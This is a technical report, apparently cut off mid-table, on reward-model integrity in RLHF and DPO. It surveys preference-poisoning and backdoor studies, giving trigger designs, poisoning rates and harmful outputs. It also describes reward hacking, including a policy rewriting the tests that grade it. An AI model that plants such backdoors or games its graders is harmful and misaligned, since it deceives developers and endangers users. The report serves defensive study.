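# The security of reward models in RLHF, and what it means for the language models tuned against them

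## What a reward model does and what its integrity means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number, meant to measure how good the answer is. People or other AI systems compare answers, and developers train the reward model on those comparisons. They then use its scores to train a language model through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer sequence that developers call post-training.

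The scores determine what the language model learns, so anyone who can change them can change the language model without direct access to it. The security of reward models concerns who could corrupt the scores, how that would affect the language model, and which checks would detect the corruption.

### From preferences to a tuned model

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). In the first stage, supervised tuning, contractors wrote good answers to prompts and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which consist of one prompt and two answers, one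 marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, so the dataset must have held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. That is too many for anyone to reread in practice, and a single reversed ranking would introduce as many as 36 wrong pairs.

The team trained the reward model on these pairs. They started with a supervised model with 6 billion parameters and replaced its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. In the last step, the language model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning, wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm) made the high-scoring ones more likely. The prompts had no human labels, so human judgement entered this step only through the reward model.

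Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. Preference datasets have grown since then. Tülu 3, a fully open training recipe from 2024, used around a million preference pairs by Lambert's count.

### The Bradley-Terry loss, with one pair worked through

To get scores out of comparisons, the developer has to assume something about how scores relate to choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength is written as *e* to the power of a score *r*, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores:

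$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_c* the chosen answer and *y_r* the rejected one. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the prompt is a request to summarise a news article. One answer is faithful and the other contains an invented quotation, and the labeller marks the faithful one as chosen. A half-trained reward model scores the faithful answer 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. Training moves the two scores a little further apart.

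If the labels are swapped, the "chosen" answer is the one with the score of 0.5, so the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. The pull on the scores reverses direction, and its size, which equals one minus the probability, rises from 0.18 to 0.82. The flipped label therefore pulls about four and a half times as hard as the original label. When a label contradicts the reward model's scores, the loss is the same whether the label is deliberately false or corrects a mistake by the model.

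Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A raw score therefore means little by itself, and nobody can vet a reward model by checking whether its scores are high.

### What the policy is trained to maximise

If the policy chased reward alone, it would soon wander into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

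$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The expectation is the average reward of the answers that the policy, π, produces. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model, π_ref. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting, and a large β keeps the policy close to the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

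The objective has an exact solution, in which the policy's probability for an answer is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The scores of the two summaries above differ by 1.5. If the starting model was equally likely to write either, then with β at 0.5 the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring summary about 20 times as often as the other. With β at 1.5, it does so about 2.7 times as often. These figures would be the same if an attacker had caused the difference in scores. The penalty limits how far the policy moves towards the outputs the reward model favours, but it does not stop the reward model from favouring the wrong ones.

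### DPO, and tuning without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues used that exact solution to do away with the reward model. Solve it for the reward, and the reward equals β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry compares two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

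This is the earlier Bradley-Terry loss, except that an answer's score is now the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy has made it, multiplied by β. The method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no reinforcement learning and no sampling from the policy during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler implementation and steadier training.

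Direct preference optimization (DPO) has mixed effects on security because it uses no separate reward model. An attacker has no reward model to swap, but developers also have none to test before training the language model, so a bad preference pair acts on the language model directly. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, treat the dependence on preference pairs as a risk that RLHF and DPO share. They also distinguish deliberately flipped labels from the random errors of tired or ill-informed annotators, because an attacker can pick which pairs to flip to steer the policy towards a chosen target.

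### Graders that are not reward models

"Grader" is the general word for whatever issues the reward during training, which is no longer always a learned reward model. One alternative is an ordinary language model with a prompt that tells it how to judge. Developers often have it score against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a scheme in which the reward is a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. Suppose a medical rubric gives weight 3 to naming the emergency symptoms and weight 1 to plain language. An answer that names the symptoms in dense jargon earns 3, and a readable answer that omits them earns 1. If the two weights are swapped, so are the rewards. The survey notes that wording, formatting and output layout can also change the scores. A prompted grader's instructions are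 easier to read than a reward model's parameters, but a small edit to the text file that holds them can change what the grader rewards.

The other alternative is a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs unit tests on code, and gives a reward if the check succeeds. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In Tülu 3 it was a small final stage on about 10,000 prompts. It was the core of training for DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, which also used preference-based reward models near the end to refine general behaviour.

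The September 2026 version of Lambert's book describes developers who train several specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten each. If each specialist has its own grader, the developer has to protect all of them. Many reasoning runs have also dropped the KL penalty, partly because their rewards seemed less open to exploitation. Without the penalty, the policy would also respond faster to a corrupted grader.

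### Integrity and accuracy

In this report, integrity means that the data, weights and reward scores are what the developer authorised, with no hidden alterations. Accuracy, which is how often the reward model ranks the better answer higher, is not evidence of integrity.

A reward model can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained in the same project predicted the choices of their own labellers 72% of the time, and those of labellers they had not trained on 70% of the time. So even a carefully built, untampered reward model disagreed with people on more than a quarter of the pairs of responses. Optimisation makes these errors matter more because it can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting flaws in the grader instead of doing what was wanted. *Reward Hacking in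 the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking in terms of the gap between the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, and the proxy that training uses in its place. For example, if raters tended to like long answers, a policy may learn to pad its answers, even with no attacker involved.

It can also be accurate and tampered with. Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data in order to change what a model learns, and the poisoning rate is the share of examples altered. One use of poisoning is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. For a reward model, Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, write the attacker's aim as a pair of inequalities:

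$$r(x,\, y_c) > r(x,\, y_r), \qquad r(x + \text{trigger},\, y_c) < r(x + \text{trigger},\, y_r)$$

A poisoned reward model ranks responses correctly on ordinary prompts but reverses the ranking when the trigger is present. In one experiment, poisoned reward models built on Llama 2 kept their accuracy on ordinary test pairs even when a tenth of the training data had been altered, so a developer who ran only that test would have passed them.

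Reward hacking and breaches of integrity overlap in at least one case. A policy with coding tools may learn to rewrite the tests that grade it, which Wang and colleagues class as reward hacking. This also breaches integrity as defined above, even though no outsider is involved, because the scores no longer come from the check that the developer authorised.

### Who could tamper, and where

| Party | Where it has access | What it could alter |
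|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Preference collection | Labels, and sometimes the prompts |
| Data supplier | Delivery of finished datasets | Any part of any pair, including the answers |
| Training platform | The machines and code that run the tuning | Stored data, the loss, reward scores, saved weights |
| Host of weights | Downloads of a reward model or starting model | The weights file |
| Employee | Potentially every stage | All of the above, plus grader prompts, rubrics and tests |
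| AI system used as grader | Labelling, or scoring during training | The labels or scores it issues |

The annotator has the least power of these and is the hardest to exclude. In the setting that Rando and Tramèr study, an annotator writes the prompt and ranks the two answers, but cannot write the answers or control what the policy produces later. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. If they had shared the comparisons equally, each would have supplied 2.5%. That is five times the smallest poisoning rate Rando and Tramèr tried, which was enough to push their reward models' accuracy below chance when the trigger was present. OpenAI screened its contractors for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful outputs, but a contractor who wanted to mislabel harmful outputs would need the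 same skill. A deliberately wrong label is also hard to notice where honest labellers disagree on a quarter of the pairs.

A supplier or a platform can do more harm with less risk of being contradicted, because it handles the data after the labellers, who could recognise their own labels, have finished with it. The AI grader is unusual among the entries in the table because it can do harm without any intent. It may carry a backdoor from its own training, or pass on its blind spots to every model it scores.

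None of these parties needs access to the finished language model. The developer who releases it and the customer or regulator who has to rely on it come last in the process. The most familiar test, accuracy on held-out pairs, can give the same result for a clean reward model and a backdoored one. Developers, customers and regulators therefore need to know which other checks (on the labels, the reward model, the tuned model, or the records of who handled each) would justify trusting the finished model.

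## Poisoned preference data

To find out how much bad data a reward model can tolerate, researchers alter a known share of a preference dataset and train on it. They can then check whether the reward model ranks answers wrongly and whether the language model tuned against it behaves badly. The first can happen without the second. In the experiment that most later studies build on, corrupting the language model took about ten times as many bad pairs as corrupting the reward model.

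Rando and Tramèr ran that experiment in 2023 on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a family of openly released models from Meta. These models are old now, so the exact percentages are dated. The study is still worth examining closely because it follows one attack through both stages and tests several of the conditions the attack depends on.

### One dishonest annotator

The setting copies how Anthropic collected harmlessness preferences in 2022. An honest annotator writes a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, then marks the less harmful of two answers from a language model. The dishonest annotator ends each prompt with a secret word and marks the more harmful answer.

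The attacker wants anyone who knows the trigger word to be able to add it to any request and get a harmful answer once the developer releases the language model. The attacker also wants the model to refuse as reliably as before when the word is absent, so that ordinary safety tests don't detect the attack.

The reward model must therefore show the inversion defined earlier. Suppose a prompt asks how to wreck a neighbour's car. A refusal scores 1.2 and a compliant answer scores −0.4, which is 1.6 lower. In a successfully poisoned reward model, adding the secret word to the prompt makes the compliant answer score higher than the refusal, although neither answer has changed.

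Searching the dataset for harmful text would flag honest work along with the attacker's, because Anthropic's annotators wrote harmful prompts on purpose to teach the model what to refuse. Having one person write each prompt and another rank the answers would probably help more. A lone attacker could still put the trigger word in a prompt, but an honest colleague would then label the answers correctly. Rando and Tramèr mention this option and note that Anthropic had not explored it, because one annotator per prompt gave good results.

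They simulated the attack instead of hiring annotators. In a random subset of Anthropic's published harmlessness data, which has about 42,500 pairs, they added the trigger to the prompts and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. Then they ran the usual sequence of supervised tuning, reward model training and PPO.

### Effect on the reward model

The table gives each reward model's accuracy on about 2,200 test pairs, first unmodified and then with the trigger added to every prompt.

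| Poisoning rate | 7B, clean | 7B, triggered | 13B, clean | 13B, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Altering 212 preference pairs reduced the 7B reward model's accuracy with the trigger present from 73.3% to 42.5%, below the 50% expected by chance. Without the trigger, its accuracy was 74.5%, slightly higher than that of the reward model trained on unaltered data. That difference could be due to sampling error alone, which is nearly two percentage points either way with 2,200 test pairs.

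A reward model with 74% clean accuracy would score 26% with the trigger if it inverted every ranking. At a 5% poisoning rate, the 7B model scored 28.2% with the trigger, so the inversion was almost complete. This explains why doubling the rate to 10% lowered accuracy by only one more point. The larger reward model was no harder to corrupt.

Accuracy measures only which of two answers the reward model scores higher, whereas reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the difference. Rando and Tramèr therefore compared the margins between the two scores. As the poisoning rate rose, the pairs with the widest correct margins without the trigger came to have the widest incorrect margins with it. So the reward model ended up rewarding the policy most for complying in the clearest cases of harm, where a refusal normally scores much higher.

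At this stage, selecting which pairs to poison gave the attacker no consistent advantage over choosing them at random. One variant altered only the pairs with the widest gap between the harmless and the harmful answer. It was a weaker attack than random choice at a poisoning rate of 0.5% (49.1% triggered accuracy) but a stronger one at 3% (29.0%). Another variant altered only prompts about murder, and its triggered accuracy was 54.4% and 30.2% at the same rates.

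Six other triggers, ranging from a single symbol to a long invented word, gave similar results, so a developer could not protect the reward model by removing known suspicious words.

### Effect on the tuned language model

In the second stage, the researchers tuned 7B and 13B language models with PPO against the poisoned 7B reward models. They then collected answers to 224 test prompts, each with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. They removed the trigger from the prompts before scoring so that any difference in score came from the answers alone.

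For both model sizes, the backdoor appeared at a poisoning rate of 5% and became stronger at 10%. In one published example, a user claiming to be a reporter asks how to plant a mayor's DNA at a crime scene. With the trigger, the 13B model tuned at a 4% poisoning rate still objected, but the one tuned at 5% agreed that the plan would be a good way to frame the mayor. Without the trigger, the 5% model told the user not to do it.

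Five per cent of this dataset is about 2,100 pairs, ten times the number that pushed the reward model below chance. One reason the second stage needs more poison is that the attacker no longer chooses which answers to label during PPO. On this evidence, Rando and Tramèr describe RLHF as surprisingly robust and suggest that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. Whether it is impractical depends on how many people do the labelling. With a workforce the size of InstructGPT's, two contractors acting together could supply 5%.

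The attack also worked with 3% of the data poisoned, under either of two conditions. The first was running PPO for a second epoch, so that the policy saw each triggered prompt twice. This gave the policy more exposure to triggered prompts than one epoch at 5%, but the backdoor was weaker, so the share of poisoned data seems to matter more than how often the policy sees it. The second condition was poisoning only the prompts about murder. That backdoor worked well on murder prompts and spread only a little to other topics.

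On prompts without the trigger, the average harmlessness score held up at every poisoning rate. At 10%, however, several of the printed answers to these prompts consist only of three dots. Such answers count as harmless, but a person reading them would have noticed that something had gone wrong. The dots may come from the training set-up rather than the poison, since the researchers call their RLHF pipeline brittle and prone to useless text.

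They also tested whether the backdoor required reinforcement learning by training 7B models on the same data with supervised tuning alone, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. These models did not learn a backdoor that carried over to unseen prompts and topics. Earlier work had used supervised tuning to plant narrow backdoors, such as a negative tone towards one named entity, with around 100 examples. Poisoning RLHF took far more data than those narrow attacks, but with enough of it, the policy applied the trigger to subjects that the attacker had never written about.

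All of this depends on two assumptions, which the paper states. The first is that the developer reuses the prompts from reward model training during PPO. Otherwise the policy would never encounter the trigger during training, and the reward model's response to it could not affect the policy. The second is that nobody checks the labels for signs of an attack. Both held in the procedure that Anthropic described in 2022. A developer can easily remove the first condition by drawing the PPO prompts from another source, but an attacker who can also insert text into that source restores it.

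Another limitation could bias the results in either direction. The answers in Anthropic's dataset came from Anthropic's models, not the Llama models under attack. In a live project, an attacker would see answers from the model the developer is tuning and could adapt the prompts to it.

### A trigger defined by tone

Poisoning can succeed below the 5% threshold. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the fixed-word attack as a baseline for a new attack, on the same Anthropic data but with mostly newer models. They altered only violent requests. With 1% of the data poisoned, two PPO-tuned models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, gave harmful answers to about 62% of the violent requests that contained the trigger word.

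The results are not directly comparable with those from 2023, for several reasons. Poisoning only violent requests resembles the single-topic attack that had worked at 3%. The researchers measured the share of answers that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged harmful, not the average reward. (Human checkers agreed with GPT-4.1 on 98.5% of 200 samples.) They had also tuned their training settings on the fixed-word attack, which helped the attacker and which no real developer would do. And the tuned models were not very safe to begin with, since they gave harmful answers to between 22% and 24% of normal inputs. Even so, a developer would have been wrong to conclude from the older result that 1% of bad labels could be ignored.

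The new attack's trigger is an angry tone combined with a violent request, rather than a fixed word. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry remarks about work, sport, politics and other subjects, added some of them to violent prompts and flipped the labels. Then they tested the tuned models on angry remarks that had not appeared in training.

Most of the tests used DPO, so there was no reward model to measure. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 71.7% of violent requests containing angry remarks not seen in training when 1% of the data was poisoned, and to 85.6% when 10% was. These rates overstate the effect of the tone trigger, because models poisoned with the fixed word, which were not trained to react to anger, still gave harmful answers to 47.8% and 51.2% of such requests. The differences, 24 and 34 percentage points, are a better estimate of the trigger's effect.

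The effect was somewhat smaller with PPO than with DPO. For Gemma-2B, the rate of harmful answers was 57.3% with PPO and 61.7% with DPO at 1% poisoning, and 69.2% and 76.0% at 10%. This fits the idea that a separate reward model reduces the effect of the poison, but the reduction is small.

When the trigger is a tone, there is no repeated string to search for, so filters that look for rare words have little to find. The attacker also does not have to be present when the backdoor fires, because ordinary users can set it off by being angry, without knowing that there is a trigger, whereas a secret word can be used only by people who know it. In a further test, Dutta and colleagues sent violent requests without a trigger and, when the model refused, followed up with an angry remark. The model gave in within three attempts 75% of the time.

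### Flipping labels without touching the text

An annotator who only ranks answers cannot add a word or a tone to a prompt. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) therefore limited the attacker to reversing labels. The attacker wants a language model to write longer answers, which cost more because providers charge by the token (a word or part of a word). They used LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, and flipped 5% of the labels in a public dataset of 330,000 preference pairs about safety.

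The study compared two ways of choosing which preference labels to reverse. The simpler one picked at random from the pairs in which the shorter answer had won. The other, RankPoison, was designed to find reversals that would favour longer answers as much as possible while disturbing the safety ranking as little as possible.

| Training labels | Average answer length | Answers longer than the clean model's | Reward model's accuracy on safety | Harmful answers |
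|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 63.1 tokens | – | 69.9% | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped, random choice | 73.5 tokens | 57.1% | 69.9% | 13.7% |
| 5% flipped, RankPoison | 85.6 tokens | 73.1% | 69.0% | 9.9% |

RankPoison made the tuned model's answers 36% longer on average. The paper claims that the attack did not hurt safety, but the evidence is mixed. A clean reward model scored the poisoned language model's answers slightly higher than the clean language model's, but the share of answers that a separate moderation model classed as harmful rose by a third.

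The row for random choice is arguably the more worrying for a developer, because the reward model's accuracy on safety barely changed, but the language model tuned against it gave almost twice as many harmful answers.

A test for length bias would have misled the developer as well. The clean reward model scored the longer of two answers higher in 41.5% of test pairs, and the poisoned one in 50.2%, so the poisoned model would have seemed more neutral. The corruption shows only in comparison with a clean reward model, which the victim of an attack does not have.

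Wang and colleagues also made a version triggered by questions that begin with "How". The tuned model gave longer answers than the clean model to 70.2% of those questions and to 54.4% of other prompts. The trigger required adding no words to the data.

The paper presents the attacker as an annotator, but in the more effective version of the attack, the attacker has to see the whole dataset and score it with a clean reward model to pick the best reversals. A data supplier or a training platform could do this more easily than an annotator.

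An overlapping team took label flipping further. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, considered an attacker who can flip at most *B* labels and wants to promote certain target answers. The attacker's goal is

$$\max_{\text{at most } B \text{ flips}} \;\; \sum_{c \,\in\, C} P_x\big(r(c) \ge r(x)\big)$$

Here *C* is the set of targets, *x* is a competing answer drawn at random and *r* is the reward model trained on the flipped labels. The sum is largest when every target outranks every competitor. An attacker who wants to demote the targets minimizes the sum instead, for example to keep accurate vaccine information out of a chatbot's answers.

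The team tested this on safety preferences for LLaMA-7B, on simulated robots and Atari games, and on product recommendations. For the language model, flipping 0.3% of the labels gave the attack a success rate of nearly 100%. In many of the other cases, attacks came close to 100% success with 1% to 10% of the labels flipped. No method of choosing which labels to flip was best in every case, and simple methods that flipped the comparisons most similar to the target often did as well as elaborate ones.

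These success rates are for the reward model. In a secondary part of their work, Wu and colleagues also tested language models tuned with RLHF and report a significant effect on them. They are less concerned about detection than Rando and Tramèr, whose poisoned reward models lost almost no accuracy. They argue that people's preferences differ so much that a developer might see accuracy drop by more than ten percentage points and still attribute it to disagreement among annotators.

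### Adding pairs, or supplying the reward model

A data supplier, unlike an annotator, can add whole preference pairs. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who wants a language model to keep mentioning a particular company, group or cause, either favorably or with hostility. The six targets included Coca-Cola, Shell and refugees, and the attack did not rely on a trigger in the prompt.

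The researchers had a language model rewrite good answers to mention the target. They then added pairs that ranked such an answer above an ordinary rejected one, and pairs that ranked answers lower for mentioning the target in the wrong tone. They added 3,500 pairs to a dataset of 349,000 from Reddit, a poisoning rate of 1%, and 2,000 pairs to Anthropic's helpfulness dataset of 44,000, a rate of about 4.6%.

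As in the other studies, accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed the same, at about 72% for one dataset and 73% for the other. But on Anthropic's data, clean reward models scored the planted answer above the original good one 22% of the time on average, and poisoned ones did so 88% of the time. On the Reddit data, the rate rose from 65% to 90%. The clean reward model there already scored most of the machine-written answers above the Reddit users' replies, so part of the bias did not come from the poisoning.

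For the second stage, the team used a simpler method, best-of-N, instead of PPO. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the one with the highest score, and the next round of supervised tuning uses those answers. The team counted an attack as successful if, after three rounds, mentions in the desired tone had been rising and had reached at least 10% of the test prompts. By that standard, 18 of 24 attempts succeeded. Favourable mentions were much easier to produce than hostile ones. In ten of the twelve favourable cases, at least 95% of the prompts produced a mention in the desired tone, whereas five of the hostile cases stayed at or below 3%.

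The most successful attacks would also be the easiest to notice. A user who asks about tax returns and gets an answer about Coca-Cola will suspect something, and Baumgärtner and colleagues concede that the attack can be too aggressive. An attack that produced only occasional mentions would be harder to catch.

The developer used the planted answers in the first round of supervised tuning as well as to train the reward model, so the researchers looked at what each use contributed to the attack. Attacks generally failed when the reward model scored the planted answer above the original less than about 83% of the time. They succeeded whenever the language model already mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its answers before the reward model was used. When the researchers had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned language model's answers, it picked few that mentioned the target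 unless most of them did.

This suggests an easy precaution, which is to get the data for the reward model and the data for supervised tuning from different sources, so that one bad supplier cannot poison both. The evidence for it is indirect, because the researchers re-ranked existing answers and did not tune a new language model with the clean reward model.

In *BadGPT*, the earliest of these studies, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker the most control. They imagined a developer who downloads a reward model, and even the reinforcement learning code, from a malicious provider. They trained a small reward model on 50,000 film reviews with a poisoning rate of 10%, and used it to tune GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-2 had to say whether a review was positive or negative, and the trigger was meant to make it answer wrongly.

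The attack succeeded 97.2% of the time in the reward model and 98.4% of the time in the tuned model. Clean accuracy in the tuned model was 92.6%, against 93.8% without the attack. The attack therefore did not weaken between the two stages, in contrast to what Rando and Tramèr found later that year. The set-up probably explains the difference. The attacker made sure that the trigger appeared during reinforcement learning, and with only two possible answers the policy was almost certain to produce the wrong one at some point. The experiments, which Shi and colleagues call initial, show that a poisoned reward model can carry a backdoor into a language model, but they do not show how easily this would happen with open-ended answers.

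### Correct labels on altered images

Flipped labels can be detected because a second annotator who looks at the same pairs may disagree with the first, and enough disagreements can reveal who flipped them. *BADREWARD* (Duan, Yao et al., 2025) describes an attack on image generators that avoids this by using only labels that an honest annotator would give.

The attacker supplies the images, and other people label them. Each preferred image looks ordinary to a person, but small changes to it cause the image encoder, the part of the reward model that turns a picture into numbers, to encode something a person can't see in it. In one experiment, the annotator sees a picture of an old man without glasses and genuinely prefers it. The reward model processes it as a picture of an old man with glasses, and so learns to reward glasses whenever the prompt contains the word "old".

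The researchers tuned two image generators, Stable Diffusion v1.4 and SD Turbo, against reward models trained on about 13,000 pairs, up to 3% of which were poisoned. They then measured how often the unrequested feature appeared in the generators' images. A clean SD Turbo drew glasses on about 11% of old people. After the attack with disguised images, the rate was between 73% and 83%, depending on which image generator the attacker had used to make them.

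The paper also gives higher figures, up to 100%, but these come from a version where the winning images openly showed the feature. Even then, SD Turbo's success rate on newly written prompts ranged from 6% to 75% when the aim was to add blood to pictures of traffic accidents. The trigger did not have to match exactly. When prompts said "elderly" instead of "old", the poisoned model still produced far more glasses than a clean model would, so removing one word from user prompts would not have stopped the effect.

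Duan and colleagues used CLIP, an openly available encoder, both to make the disguise and to build their reward models. The attack may work less well against a developer whose encoder the attacker cannot obtain. It also relies on the fact that people can miss tiny changes to an image. Changes to text are harder to hide, although the planted answers in Baumgärtner and colleagues' study resembled the original good answers so closely that an honest annotator could have preferred many of them.

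### Comparing the poisoning rates

| Study | What the attacker altered | Aim | Poisoning rate | Result | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Prompts and labels; also supplied the reward model | Wrong verdict on film reviews | 10% | 98% success | Reward model and tuned model |
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | Harmful answers to any request | 0.5% for the reward model, 5% for the tuned model | Triggered accuracy of 42.5%; backdoor in the tuned model | Reward model and tuned model |
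| Wang and colleagues | Labels | Longer answers | 5% | 73% of answers longer | Reward model and tuned model |
| Wu and colleagues | Labels | Promote or demote a target | 0.3% in the language model case | Nearly 100% success | Mainly the reward model |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Added new pairs | Mentions of an entity | 1% and 4.6% | 18 of 24 attempts succeeded | Reward model and tuned model |
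| Duan and colleagues | Images, with correct labels | Unrequested feature in pictures | 3% | 73% to 83% success | Mainly the tuned model |
| Dutta and colleagues | Prompts and labels | Harmful answers to angry, violent requests | 1% | 72% harmful answers | Tuned model |

The poisoning rates in the column come from attacks on different tasks, so the attack with the lowest rate, 0.3%, is not necessarily the most dangerous. Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reward model ranks chosen targets above their competitors. The second stage of Rando and Tramèr's attack succeeds if a language model abandons its refusals on any subject when its input contains one particular word. That is a much larger change, so it is not surprising that it required more poisoned data.

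The studies also differ in how the poison reached the language model. Rando and Tramèr, Baumgärtner and colleagues, and Dutta and colleagues also used poisoned answers in supervised tuning, so part of the effect may have bypassed preference training. Rando and Tramèr state that their attack works without that step. Wang and colleagues provide the cleaner test for text, because their supervised tuning used an unrelated, unaltered dataset. The flipped labels could therefore affect the language model only through the reward model, and the answers still became longer.

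Percentages also don't show how much work an attack takes. One per cent of the Reddit dataset was 3,500 pairs, and 4.6% of Anthropic's helpfulness data was only 2,000. The effort of adding pairs to a public dataset depends on the absolute number, while an annotator's influence depends on their share of the labelling, which shrinks as the developer hires more people.

Nobody can yet calculate a safe limit from these results. None of the seven studies tuned a language model with more than 13 billion parameters, and they used public datasets without the quality checks that a large developer might apply. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a theoretical study of such attacks, described the existing research as entirely empirical. Each rate in the table is therefore an amount of poison that was enough in one setting, and an attacker who chose the pairs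 better might have needed less.

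## How a corrupted reward model changes the language model

Rando and Tramèr pushed the accuracy of their reward models below chance by poisoning 0.5% of the data, but needed to poison about 5% to plant a backdoor in the language model. Much of that difference comes from the reinforcement learning objective, which keeps the tuned model close to the model it started from. The rest arises because training can reward only the answers that the language model generates.

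### The optimum of the regularised objective

For one prompt *x*, the objective given earlier can be written as a sum over all possible answers:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The solution, stated earlier without a proof, is a policy π* that multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β). Dividing by the total, *Z*, makes the probabilities add up to one:

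$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward as β log(π*/π_ref) + β log *Z*. Put that into the objective, and the terms containing π_ref cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

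The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π* itself. As Rafailov and colleagues point out, even estimating *Z* takes a lot of computation, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Developers therefore approach π* by trial and error, with PPO or a similar algorithm.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that two reward models have the same optimal policy if their scores differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. If a corrupted reward model added 5 points to every answer whenever the trigger appeared in the prompt, the extra factor would cancel against *Z* and the policy would not change. To affect the policy, an attacker has to change how the reward model scores answers to the same prompt relative to each other.

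### The same corruption with different starting points

Suppose a prompt with the trigger has two possible answers, a refusal and a harmful one. The corrupted reward model scores the harmful answer 2 points higher, and β is 0.5. Tuning then multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by exp(2/0.5), or about 54.6.

If the starting model gave the harmful answer to 1% of triggered requests, the odds rise from 1:99 to 54.6:99, a probability of about 36%. If it gave that answer one time in a million, the probability rises to only about 5 in 100,000. The effect of the same corrupted reward model therefore depends heavily on how often the starting model already gave the harmful answer.

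| Starting probability of the harmful answer | Gap 1, β 0.5 | Gap 2, β 0.5 | Gap 2, β 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
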